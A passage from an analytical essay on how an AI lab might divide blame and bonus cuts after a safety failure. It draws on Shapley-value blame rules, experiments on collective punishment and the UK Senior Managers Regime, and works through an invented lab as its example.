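The Shapley value is one of five rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues compare. They study cooperating agents, which could be people or software, and measure harm as the gap between what the agents achieved and the best they could have achieved together. All five rules start from how much of that harm each possible combination of agents could have prevented.

Under the simplest method, marginal contribution, each agent pays for the harm it could have prevented alone. At the lab, leadership and policy staff would each pay the full $12 million, and the other two groups would pay nothing. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every combination of the other agents instead of every order. Under this index, leadership and policy staff would pay $4.5 million each and the other two groups $1.5 million each. These shares add up to $12 million,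 but in other cases the total can exceed the harm.

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without blaming any group of agents for more than that group could have prevented. Neither engineering nor research could have prevented anything alone, so both pay nothing. Leadership and policy staff share the $12 million, but the rule doesn't specify how to divide it between them.

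Triantafyllou and colleagues propose their own rule, called average participation. For each combination of agents, it divides the preventable harm equally among the members who could have helped to prevent it, then averages the results over all combinations. Leadership and policy staff would pay $3 million each, and engineering and research $2.2 million each. Nobody would pay the remaining $1.6 million.

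The table shows which rules have the properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues consider desirable.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the harm | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the harm | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker form |
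| Rationality: no combination of agents gets more blame than the harm it could have prevented | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symmetry: agents who contributed equally get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invariance: an agent who made no difference in any combination gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on what an agent adds to each combination, and never falls as that grows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
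| Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for doing better while the others do the same as before | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. It lacks performance monotonicity, which matters a good deal if the penalty is meant to improve behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Their proof uses a game between two agents, and it also works for two teams.

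Suppose a flaw will cost a lab $2 million if two teams both ignore it. Either team could prevent the whole loss with a full repair. Either could instead apply a quick patch, which limits the loss to $1.1 million but stops a full repair from working. If both teams do nothing, each could have prevented the whole loss, so under the Shapley value each pays $1 million. If team A applies the patch and team B does nothing, team B could not have reduced the remaining loss, while team A could have prevented all of it by choosing the full repair. Team A therefore pays the entire $1.1 million, which is $100,000 more than if it had done nothing, even though its patch saved the lab $900,000.

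*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* is more favourable to the Shapley value. It finds that the value gives people who might cause harm the best possible incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. The two results are compatible because this one concerns whether self-interested people will together settle on the right level of care, while the other concerns whether every single improvement is rewarded. But a lab's pay penalty would seldom provide full compensation, since the losses from a serious failure could easily exceed all the bonuses that the staff involved have at stake.

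Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every purpose. A lab that wants to divide a fixed sum has good reason to use the Shapley value. Marginal contribution is safer if the lab mainly wants each team to do better next time, but it would charge the engineers and researchers nothing for leaving the lab without a filter.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) uses the term "responsibility void" for a responsibility gap, a case where no one is responsible for the outcome. Some voids exist only under the but-for test. Suppose two engineers each leave a hole in a filter, and either hole alone would have caused the failure. Neither engineer is pivotal, because the other's hole would still have caused it, but each has some degree of responsibility and a Shapley value of 1/2. Ferey and Dehez have applied the Shapley value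 to legal cases like this, where several wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm.

Other voids are harder to remove. Suppose a committee of three may launch a model only if separate majority votes find that the tests were adequate, the filter works and monitoring is in place. Each member doubts a different point, so all three think the launch is a mistake. But each point passes by two votes to one, and the model is launched. If an attack follows, a formula based on causes would charge all three equally, because any of them could have stopped the launch by changing a yes to a no. It is less clear that any of them did something wrong, if they all voted honestly and on good evidence.

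The philosopher Philip Pettit has called this a problem of "no hands", where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that both Pettit and Thompson, who described the problem of many hands, were too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. They attribute the apparent shortfalls mainly to method. Their later paper shows that, for a large class of situations, a procedure in which no one person dictates the result can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the committee, one pair of members might be responsible for accepting the tests and another pair for accepting the filter, with nobody responsible for the launch as a whole. A lab could avoid both problems by letting one executive decide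 alone, but it would lose the protection of having several people who can say no.

A group can also be clearly at fault when each member has a decent excuse. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, the fish will die out. Each expects 10 others to overfish whatever he does, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each was right that he could not have saved the fish alone, so his individual blame is close to zero. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already noted that the fishermen as a group are almost fully to blame, but left open how to divide that blame among them.

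Friedenberg and Halpern base the group's blame on what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating and how hard that would have been. The group deserves little blame if no two of them spoke the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the fishermen. Staff at a lab can usually talk to one another easily, so "everyone else was skipping the tests too" would be a weak excuse. It would be stronger if managers had forbidden teams to discuss their work.

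The Exxon Valdez oil spill, which *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) mentions, may be an example of Thompson's point that fair individual shares can add up to less than the damage. If a lab insisted on collecting a fixed sum after a disaster of that size, it might have to charge people more than they deserved.

### How people divide blame in practice

Staff are more likely to accept a division of blame that resembles the one they would make themselves. Chockler and Halpern's measure does fairly well by this standard. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the psychologists Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it with a game in which members of a group counted triangles. The measure predicted participants' assignments of responsibility better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

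In the first experiment of *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022), 1,002 Americans recruited online each read four short stories and rated how much punishment a character deserved, from 1 to 7. In one story, Stacey notices that a climbing harness is faulty, straps her friend Kate into it anyway and asks her to go first, and Kate falls to her death. Half the stories involved an intention to harm, and half ended in a death. Participants were randomly assigned to read about either a person acting alone or the same person acting with two companions.

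Participants punished group members less than lone offenders, but only when somebody died. The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for a lone offender as for a group member when the killing was intentional, and about 1.5 times as high when it was accidental. Failed murder attempts showed no detectable difference. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that people discount each member's causal contribution to the harm but not a shared bad intention. One result did not fit this pattern, because participants wanted more punishment for people who had acted together when nobody meant harm and nobody was hurt.

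The second experiment gave weaker support. In it, 752 participants from the US and UK rated less serious harms, such as breaking someone's leg, and acts that were offensive but had no victim. On a 100-point scale, lone offenders received about 3 points more punishment than group members. Keshmirian and colleagues had predicted a larger gap for harmful acts than for victimless ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the first set of stories that each participant read, the gap was 6 points for harmful acts and not distinguishable from zero for victimless ones. However, they had not planned to analyze the first set separately, and that analysis had too few participants to compare the two gaps reliably. A follow-up with 479 people, using only victimless acts, found no significant difference between lone and group offenders.

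These people did not behave as if they were dividing a fixed amount of punishment. Dividing it among three offenders would have cut each one's punishment by about two-thirds compared with a lone offender's, and the drop of 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale is almost certainly much smaller than that. A lab that divided a penalty by the Shapley value might therefore seem lenient towards each person to outsiders.

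The three offenders in the stories did the same thing at the same time, though, whereas a lab's researchers and executives do different jobs months apart. The stories also left unclear whether one offender alone could have caused the harm, so the experiments cannot show whether this affects how people punish. One earlier study found that judges gave lone offenders harsher sentences than group offenders for the same crime, but neither a follow-up experiment nor a study of unfair behaviour in group games confirmed this.

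### What a lab would need to know

To calculate Shapley values, a lab must know what would have happened under every combination of lapses. Four groups have 16 combinations and ten people have 1,024. Only one combination occurred, so the lab has to guess the outcomes of the rest. Researchers who study AI agents can rerun an agent with some of its steps changed, which is how *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values. But a lab can't rerun a product launch with a more careful policy team. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident doesn't even make clear whether one person's refusal would have prevented the restart of 7 July.

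Small changes in the guesses can change the Shapley shares of the $12 million penalty by large amounts. The table gives the shares under different assumptions about the invented lab.

| Assumption | Leadership | Policy | Engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter mistake was enough (the original case) | $5m | $5m | $1m | $1m |
| The attack needed both filter mistakes | $3m | $3m | $3m | $3m |
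| Leadership would have overruled policy staff if they had enforced the gate | $8m | $0 | $2m | $2m |
| There was an even chance that leadership would have overruled them | $6.5m | $2.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Original case, with leadership counted as three executives who could each have stopped the launch | $8.4m in all | $2.8m | $0.4m | $0.4m |

Policy staff lose between $0 and $5 million, depending on how leadership would have reacted to an objection that nobody made. Leadership has an interest in saying that it would have listened. The last row keeps the facts the same but counts the executives separately, which raises leadership's combined penalty by $3.4 million. A lab would need to settle how to count people before a failure, because afterwards everyone would know which method would cost them the least.

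The order of events raises a similar problem. The Shapley value treats all orders of the lapses as equally likely, although the real lapses happened in only one. If policy staff were the last to lapse, counting only the real order would charge them the whole $12 million. One version of the Shapley value takes causal order into account, but *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a paper on losses caused by AI agents in finance, cites a finding that this version gives counterintuitive results outside a restricted class of models. The paper also cites an argument that a failure involving several agents often has more than one plausible attribution. Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on how the events are modeled. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's reaches it first. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the model distinguishes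 throwing a rock from hitting the bottle with it.

One cautious response is to give people the benefit of the doubt. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method Blackstone-consistent if nobody gets more blame just because the evidence is incomplete. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Their method assigns each agent the lowest blame consistent with what investigators know about the agents' behaviour. A lab could apply the same idea to its uncertainty about causes. If it could not tell whether leadership would have overruled policy staff, it would charge each group the lower of its two possible amounts: $5 million for leadership, nothing for policy staff, and $1 million each for engineering and research. It would collect $7 million of the $12 million, and the policy staff who ignored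 the gate would keep their whole bonus. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming people too little can encourage bad behaviour.

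## What does cutting everyone's bonus do?

A collective cut gives each employee a financial reason to be careful, but often a very small one. It depends on how much her care lowers the chance of a failure and how much money she would lose if the failure happened:

gain from care = fall in the chance of failure × her loss if it happens

Suppose the invented lab has 400 staff with bonuses of $200,000 each, and will cut every bonus by 20%, or $40,000, after a serious failure. One engineer could run an extra check on the filter, which would lower the chance of a failure by 0.1 percentage points, from 2% to 1.9%. Her expected gain is 0.001 × $40,000, or $40. If she works 2,000 hours a year, her bonus alone comes to $100 an hour, so $40 pays for 24 minutes of her time, while the check might take an afternoon. Even if the lab cancelled her whole bonus after a failure, her expected gain would be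 only $200.

Suppose the lab instead takes $1 million from anyone whose lapse caused a failure, and has a one-half chance of identifying the right person. The engineer's gain from the check is then 0.001 × 1/2 × $1 million, or $500. This is more than the $40 she gains under the collective cut only because the penalty is 25 times as large. An individual penalty of $40,000 would give her a gain of just $20, because she would escape it whenever the investigators got the wrong answer, while a collective cut would apply regardless of what they found. The $1 million penalty is also five times her bonus, so the lab could collect it only if she had a lot of other pay at risk, such as equity.

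The cut also costs her money for failures she can do little to prevent. With a 2% chance of failure, she loses an average of $800 a year. Running the check reduces this to $760. The remaining $760 depends on her colleagues and on luck, and she may want higher pay to make up for it.

### Larger groups

A collective penalty becomes weaker as more people share it only if the total is fixed. If a lab collected $16 million however many staff it had, each person would lose $40,000 in a lab of 400 but only $4,000 in a lab of 4,000. A 20% cut costs each person $40,000 in either lab, and the total rises to $160 million in the larger one.

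Each person in a large organisation also tends to have less influence over whether a failure happens. In a lab of 4,000, the engineer's check might lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points because other people's work matters so much more. That would weaken the incentive from every penalty that depends on a failure, including an individual one. The table shows her gain from the check in each case.

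| Situation | 20% cut for everyone | $16m shared equally | $1m individual penalty, half chance of correct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 staff, check lowers risk by 0.1 points | $40 | $40 | $500 |
| 4,000 staff, same influence | $40 | $4 | $500 |
| 4,000 staff, a tenth of the influence | $4 | $0.40 | $50 |

A lab can avoid the problem of a fixed total by cutting each bonus by a percentage. It can't do much about each person's small influence on the outcome except apply the cut to a smaller group whose members have more influence.

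### Holmström's group penalty

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out his model. Each member of a team chooses how hard to work, and nobody can observe anyone else's effort, only the team's total output. The task is to pay the members in a way that makes them work as hard as they should.

Suppose a team of ten engineers divides the value of its output equally. Each can do an extra day of work that adds $3,000 to the output and takes effort she values at $1,000. If all ten do it, each receives $3,000 and is $2,000 better off. But each engineer receives only $300 of the $3,000 she adds, so she would rather take the day off.

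Unequal shares don't solve this. An engineer makes the right choice only if she receives a full extra dollar for each dollar she adds to the output. If x is the output and sᵢ(x) is what engineer i receives, the slope of sᵢ must be 1 for every engineer. But if the team divides exactly what it produces, the payments add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1. Both conditions can hold only in a team of one, since with ten engineers, for example, slopes of 1 would add up to 10.

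Holmström's solution is to stop requiring the team to divide everything it produces. Suppose the employer pays the engineers the full $30,000 if they produce that much and nothing if they produce less. Without this rule, an engineer who took the day off while the other nine worked would receive $2,700, which is better than the $2,000 she would gain by working ($3,000 less $1,000 of effort). With the rule, she would receive nothing, so she and the others all work, and the employer never has to carry out the threat.

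The penalty works only if the money leaves the group. If the team missed the target and the employer paid the members the $27,000 anyway as a retention payment, the engineer would get her $2,700 and have no reason to work. Likewise, a lab that cut bonuses by a fifth and put the savings into next year's bonus pool would mostly be delaying people's pay.

The solution is less reliable when output depends partly on luck or when people dislike risk. In the example, the output shows for certain whether somebody took the day off. But a lab with careful staff can still have a failure, and a careless one may go years without any. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that Holmström's contract does not generally produce the best levels of effort if team members are risk-averse. He considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one person when the result is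 bad and gives that person the money the others lose. Rasmusen finds that it can produce the best levels of effort in more situations than any other contract that keeps the money in the team, but a lab would have a hard time explaining it to staff.

A group penalty can also fail when luck plays no part. An engineer who expects a colleague to take the day off expects the team to miss its target whatever she does, so she may as well take the day off too. The penalty therefore works only if people trust each other to do their part, which is easier in a team of ten than in a lab of 400. For somewhat different reasons, *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) also finds that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output.

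### What colleagues can see

The engineer's check is worth $40 to her. It is also worth $40 to each of her 399 colleagues, or $15,960 to all of them together, so they have a reason to make sure she does it. No colleague would gain enough to spend an afternoon persuading her, but messaging her to ask whether the check is done takes a minute or two.

In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, Kandel and Lazear (1992) use this kind of reasoning to explain why profit sharing might motivate workers even when each person's share is tiny. They examine how shared profits interact with shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring. A worker who would ignore losing $40 may still not want to be the person who cost their colleagues a total of $40,000.

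*Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* argues that a share in the profits may be too small to make people work harder but large enough to make them report a colleague who shirks to managers, especially if they tend to repay good or bad treatment in kind. In an experiment, workers who shared in the firm's profits were more willing to give managers accurate information about their peers.

All this depends on whether colleagues can see what the others are doing. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991) examines the same condition in insurance. People with insurance may take less care, and their family and friends often help with losses the insurer does not cover. This help is beneficial if family and friends can observe each other's care perfectly, but harmful if they know no more than the insurer does.

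At the invented lab, another engineer could open the filter's settings, see that it was off in the interface other companies used, and probably understand why that mattered. A researcher would be less likely to look, and neither could easily tell whether policy staff had held the second review. A cut that covered the engineering team might make its members check one another's work. Extending the cut to all 400 staff would add many people who had money at stake but no way to see the problem.

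The lab could partly change this by publishing a list of the tests and reviews required for each launch, with the name of whoever had completed each one. Everyone could then see what was missing. Even a researcher who didn't understand the filter could ask why its line was blank.

### When it pays to keep quiet

A collective cut gives staff a reason to speak up before a failure, but a reason to keep quiet after one. Suppose an engineer discovers that attackers have been using the model for weeks and nobody else has noticed. If she reports it, she loses $40,000 and her colleagues lose almost $16 million between them. If she says nothing and the failure has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, she loses only $12,000 on average. Under an individual penalty, she would lose nothing by reporting somebody else's mistake.

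Peer pressure then discourages her from speaking up. The colleagues who would have nagged her to run the check now stand to lose $40,000 each if she talks, and the more closely they watch each other, the more easily they can find out who did.

A lab could respond with a larger cut for failures that staff conceal. With a 30% chance of discovery, that cut would have to exceed $133,333 per person to make silence cost more than reporting. Alternatively, the lab could combine a larger cut for concealment with a smaller one for prompt reporting. If staff lost $20,000 each when they reported a failure themselves and $80,000 when somebody else discovered it, silence would cost each of them $24,000 on average, which is more than reporting would. But the smaller cut also weakens the engineer's incentive to run the check. If she expects her colleagues to report any failure promptly, her gain from running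 it falls from $40 to $20.

The case for leniency is strong at an AI lab because different people often have different pieces of the evidence, as they did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. If a penalty made any of them more reluctant to mention what they had seen, it could do more harm than the extra care it encouraged would prevent.

### Experiments on effort

Economists often study collective penalties with a public goods game, in which each player divides her money between herself and a shared project. The project benefits everybody, but each player earns the most by keeping her money and letting the others contribute.

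In *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021), 108 students at Columbia University played 15 rounds of this game in groups of three. Each player received 20 tokens per round, worth five cents each. Every token put into the project paid half a token to each of the three players. A computer had a one in three chance of checking each group's contributions. In some groups, a player who had contributed fewer than 11 tokens lost 7 tokens if the computer checked. In others, all three players lost 7 tokens if the computer checked and any of them had contributed fewer than 11. In some groups, players could also punish another player directly by paying one token to take away two.

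The collective fine did no better than the individual one. When players could not punish each other, they contributed an average of 8.1 tokens under the collective fine and 8.2 under the individual fine. When they could, they contributed 10.0 under the collective fine and 11.4 under the individual fine. This went against the theory of peer monitoring, which predicts that a collective fine will do best when players can discipline each other.

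The size of the fine may explain part of the result. Meeting the threshold cost a player 5.5 tokens, because she contributed 11 and got 5.5 back. Falling short cost her only 2.3 tokens on average under the individual fine, because the computer checked a third of the time. A purely selfish player would have risked the fine under either rule. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether players would contribute more to spare the others a fine, and on average they did not.

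The evidence that the collective fine was worse is weaker than it looks. Each version of the game had only eight to ten groups, and members of a group influenced each other over 15 rounds. Chapkovski seems to have treated every decision as independent, which would overstate the strength of the evidence. In his simplest regressions, which combine the games with and without peer punishment, collective fines had no statistically significant effect. He also found that, where players could punish each other, men contributed more under the collective fine and women contributed less. He had not set out to study this difference, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

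Chapkovski describes only one earlier experiment with a directly comparable design, in an unpublished 2007 paper by Dickson. In each group of five, one randomly chosen player was the authority and could punish the other four collectively. Some authorities earned more when the group contributed more, just as a lab's board benefits when staff are careful. In those groups, according to Chapkovski, collective punishment had a subtle and short-lived positive effect. Other authorities wanted the group to contribute less, and published summaries conflict on what happened in their groups.

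*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) got better results by changing when players decided on the penalty. Players were in groups of four for 50 rounds, and each either contributed all 20 of her tokens or kept them. Everybody saw the total, but the information about each player's choice was wrong 40% of the time. This is a little like a failure at a lab, where the harm is obvious but the evidence about who caused it may be poor.

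In one version, players decided whether to punish the whole group after they had seen the total. In another, they decided before anybody contributed, and the penalty applied automatically if any player kept her tokens. In both versions, each player stated a preference, and the computer carried out one of the four preferences at random. The penalty took 20 tokens from every player.

Over the last ten rounds, players contributed about 30% of the time when they could decide on a group penalty only afterwards, compared with 34% when there was no punishment. When they could commit to the group penalty in advance, they contributed 62% or 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's analyses is used. Individual penalties also worked better when players committed to them in advance, with contributions rising from 29% to 50%. Among penalties committed to in advance, collective ones did better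 than individual ones, but the difference was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for committing in advance than for making the penalty collective.

Deciding on a penalty after the failure works badly because carrying it out costs everyone money and can no longer change what happened. As Duell and colleagues note, Holmström observed that a team has no reason to destroy what it has produced. A lab's board has a similar problem after a failure, because it needs the staff to repair the damage and may fear that a pay cut will send them to a competitor. Staff who foresee this have less reason to take the threat seriously. A rule that the lab publishes before the launch is harder to abandon.

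The penalty also raised contributions more when more of the group supported it. Since the computer picked one player's preference at random, Duell and colleagues could compare groups with the same number of supporters, with and without the penalty. When three of the four players supported it, players contributed 92% of the time with the penalty and 56% without it. With one supporter, the figures were 55% and 44%, a difference that could easily be chance, and players earned slightly less with the penalty because they kept triggering it. A lab that imposed a collective cut on unwilling staff might get a similar result.

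### Experiments on honesty

Other experiments test whether a collective penalty stops people lying for money. They are more relevant to an employee who marks a skipped test as complete than to one who makes an honest mistake.

In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, 49 economics students in Israel were promised 10 shekels per dot for rolling a die in private and reporting the number. Honest reports should average about 3.5, but theirs averaged 4.18. The experimenters told them that many had cheated, cancelled the payments and asked them to roll again. This time, if the average was above 3.5, almost everyone would pay a fine equal to the difference. The average rose to 5.02, and the share of students claiming a six rose from 30% to 55%.

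A second class of 57 students went through the same procedure without the threat. Their average rose from 4.21 to 4.35, a change that could be due to chance. The fine therefore seems to have increased the cheating.

The arithmetic helps explain why. A student who added one dot to her report gained 10 shekels, but raised the average by only 1/49 of a dot, which added about 0.2 shekels to each person's fine. An honest student expected to pay for everybody else's lies, and could get her money back by lying too. However, only one class faced the threat, and its students had just heard that many of their classmates were cheating. That news, or something else particular to the class, could have affected the result.

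Larger studies found the opposite. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* summarises four experiments in which participants thought of a number, saw a random number on a screen, and received money if they said the two matched. Nobody could tell whether an individual was lying, but the researchers could estimate how much lying there was overall from the number of matches. The threat of a collective penalty reduced dishonesty by roughly 40%, which Schild describes as similar to the effect of individual penalties in other studies. The experiments, along with two surveys about who supports collective punishment, involved more than 11,000 people in Denmark, the UK and the US.

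The money at stake may not have caused the improvement. For *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues had 1,556 people play the same game. One group faced a collective penalty if the amount of lying exceeded a threshold. The penalty was too weak to make honesty more profitable for any one person, just as a loss of $40 may be too weak to make an engineer run a check, but it still reduced lying. Another group was told that lying should stay below the same threshold but faced no penalty, and it lied even less.

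Xiao and colleagues suggest that a collective penalty makes people more honest by showing them what others disapprove of, but also encourages them to calculate whether lying is worthwhile. If the same is true at a lab, clearly telling staff that nobody may skip the second review could work as well as threatening their bonuses. Their account is a conference abstract with few details, and participants who would never meet again may respond to a stated norm differently from colleagues under pressure to finish a launch.

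*The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared group and individual penalties in a tax-reporting game. It found that the risk of a penalty made people 14.2 percentage points more likely to comply with the rules, and that group penalties increased compliance by 5.6 points more than individual ones. According to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*, the study had more than 700 participants, all in the UK, and the result suggests that concern for others affects how honestly people behave.

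Another explanation is that the group penalty put each person at greater risk of a fine. Participants were in groups of three, and the plan was to audit reports with a probability of 30%. *A slap on the wrist, for whom?* (Rahal, 2025) includes the reviews of the study's design. One reviewer of an early version pointed out that everyone's chance of paying a fine goes up when each person's report can trigger a fine for all three. If all three cheated, that chance would rise from 30% to about 66%. The researchers later revised the design to the reviewer's satisfaction, but a group penalty still gives each person more ways to lose money.

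On balance, these experiments suggest that a collective penalty can reduce deliberate dishonesty, though the classroom experiment shows that it can also backfire when people expect others to cheat. Its effect on effort is less certain and seems to depend on whether people accept the rule beforehand. The effort games used groups of three to five people who repeatedly made the same simple choice. None of them resembles 400 people doing different jobs for months, most of whom could do little to prevent the failure.

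### Who should share the cut?

Most participants in Chapkovski's experiment thought collective fines were unfair. At the invented lab, a 20% cut for all 400 staff would take $40,000 even from a recruiter who had never heard of the skipped test.

One common defence of collective penalties is that the other members of the group were negligent for not stopping the wrongdoer when they could have. Another, which Chapkovski quotes from the legal scholar Levinson, is that group members, whether or not they did anything wrong, are in a good position to identify, monitor and control whoever is responsible, and the threat of a penalty will make them do so. Neither argument applies to the recruiter, because she could not have stopped the launch and threatening her bonus would not have helped her notice the filter.

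If these are the reasons for a collective cut, it should cover only the people who could have prevented the failure because they had the authority to delay a launch, pay for more tests or insist on a review. The lab still wouldn't have to determine which of them was most at fault. They also have more influence over the risk, so the cut gives them a stronger incentive to reduce it. Suppose ten executives have bonuses of $1 million, and each could lower the chance of a failure by one percentage point by insisting on proper reviews. A 20% cut would cost each of them $200,000, so each would have an expected gain of $2,000 from insisting on the reviews, 50 times as much as the engineer gains from her check. The lab would collect $2 million after a failure instead of $16 million.

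Outsiders may also find a bonus cut easier to accept when those losing money had a say in the decision that led to the failure. In *Collective punishment depends on collective responsibility and political organization*, Pereira, Berent and colleagues (2015) found that people support collective punishment more when they see the group as collectively responsible, and that this effect is stronger for democratic groups than for undemocratic ones. The study was not about companies, but an executive committee that votes on a launch resembles a democratic group more than the rest of the staff does.

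Some large companies have limited collective cuts to senior people. Qantas, the Australian airline, reduced its executives' bonuses after a data breach in 2025. Commonwealth Bank of Australia also cut bonuses for its executives as a group. In 2024, Microsoft instead linked part of its senior leaders' pay to security. With such a link, leaders know in advance that their pay depends on security, whereas a cut that the board decides on after a breach may surprise them. The experiment by Duell and colleagues supports setting the rule in advance.

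These cases show that boards are willing to cut executives' pay without first dividing the blame among them, but we can't tell from them whether the cuts made anyone more careful. After a serious failure, a company usually changes its controls too, and sometimes its managers, so any later improvement could have several causes.

Commonwealth Bank also shows a weakness of treating executives as a group. In 2018, an inquiry set up by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, criticised the bank's collegial style of decision-making. Executives who trust each other and decide by consensus may be slow to challenge a colleague about problems in his area. A shared pay cut might give them a reason to challenge each other, but it might also confirm their view that everyone was responsible for the problem, which would leave no particular person responsible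 for fixing it.

A shared cut is also unfair to an executive who opposed the decision. If the invented lab's head of research had voted to delay the launch, she would lose as much as the colleagues who outvoted her. The lab could exempt anyone who objected in writing, but then every cautious executive would object before every launch, and the board would learn nothing from the objections. A better test might be whether she used her powers, for example by refusing to approve her own team's incomplete results.

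Westpac, another Australian bank, combined the two methods in 2020, applying some reductions to a group and others to individuals. At the invented lab, the board might take 10% from all ten executives and a further 30% from whoever had waived the second review. The head of research would still lose $100,000 for a launch she had opposed, but the person who waived the review would lose four times as much.

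## What must a senior manager answer for under the UK regime?

Since 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has held senior bankers to a duty to take reasonable steps in the areas they run. Under a similar executive duty, the invented lab's head of research could keep her bonus after a launch she had opposed, as long as she had taken reasonable steps in her own area. Breaching the UK duty can lead to a fine or another sanction from a regulator, but it does not in itself reduce anyone's pay. Separate rules cover when banks should cut bonuses.

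The regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose recommendations led to it, complained in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. According to a Citibank newsletter, the commission and Parliament's Treasury Committee were concerned that the regulator of the time had failed to discipline bankers after the crisis, and expected a new system to produce more cases.

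Two regulators run the regime, and banks answer to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### Who answers for what

The Senior Managers Regime covers a firm's most senior roles, which the regulators call senior management functions. A regulator must approve each person before they start. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes the other two parts of the wider Senior Managers and Certification Regime. One requires firms to confirm every year that staff in other roles that could cause significant harm are fit and proper. The other requires almost all staff to follow basic conduct rules.

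Each senior management function (SMF) has a number. The chief risk officer holds SMF4, for example, and the head of internal audit holds SMF5. SMF18 is for an executive who is the most senior person in charge of an area of the business and holds no other function, so a firm can't leave an important department without a senior manager just because its head has an unusual job title.

When a firm applies for approval of a senior manager, it submits the person's statement of responsibilities. It has to revise the statement if those responsibilities change significantly. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects firms to break each senior manager's responsibilities into key tasks and write these down, according to *Remuneration* (2025), its guidance on bankers' pay.

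The firm must also keep a management responsibilities map, which shows how these responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. A map makes gaps easier to see. At the invented lab, it might have shown that somebody answered for the filter in the chat product but nobody answered for it in the interface other companies used.

The conduct rules require everyone they cover to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and to make sure it complies with regulatory requirements. If they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and supervise the work. They must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about.

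In addition to these rules, the duty of responsibility lets a regulator act against a senior manager when the firm has broken a requirement in the area that manager is in charge of.

### What the regulator must prove

Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out three kinds of misconduct for which the FCA can discipline a person. One is breaking a conduct rule, and another is being knowingly concerned in a firm's breach. The third, in section 66A(5), is the duty of responsibility. Section 66B(5) contains the equivalent test for the PRA. Under either section, the regulator must prove that:

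- the person was a senior manager of the firm at the time;
- the firm was breaking a relevant regulatory requirement;
- the senior manager was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred;
- the senior manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

Suppose the rules require a bank to screen payments for signs of money laundering. A software update switches off the screening in the bank's mobile app, and nobody notices for six weeks. The chief operating officer is the senior manager responsible for payments. The regulator could easily prove the first three elements, because she held the role, the bank broke the rule, and her statement of responsibilities covers payments. The case would depend on the fourth. Even if she could not have known about the update in advance,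 the regulator could argue that she should have received a weekly count of screened payments, which would have let her stop the breach after a week.

The regulator doesn't have to work out how much of the failure was her doing, or divide the blame between her and the engineer who wrote the update. None of the four elements requires it to show that she was pivotal, or that the steps she left out would have worked. This avoids most of the difficulties with Shapley values and counterfactuals, but only because the person to examine is already fixed by law as the one in charge of the area.

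The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could penalise the bank as well as the senior manager. Its *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* describes disciplining senior managers and other individuals as one of the regulator's key tools for deterring breaches. In some cases the FCA may act against both the individual and the firm. In others it may decide not to act against the firm, for instance if the firm took all reasonable steps to prevent what the individual did.

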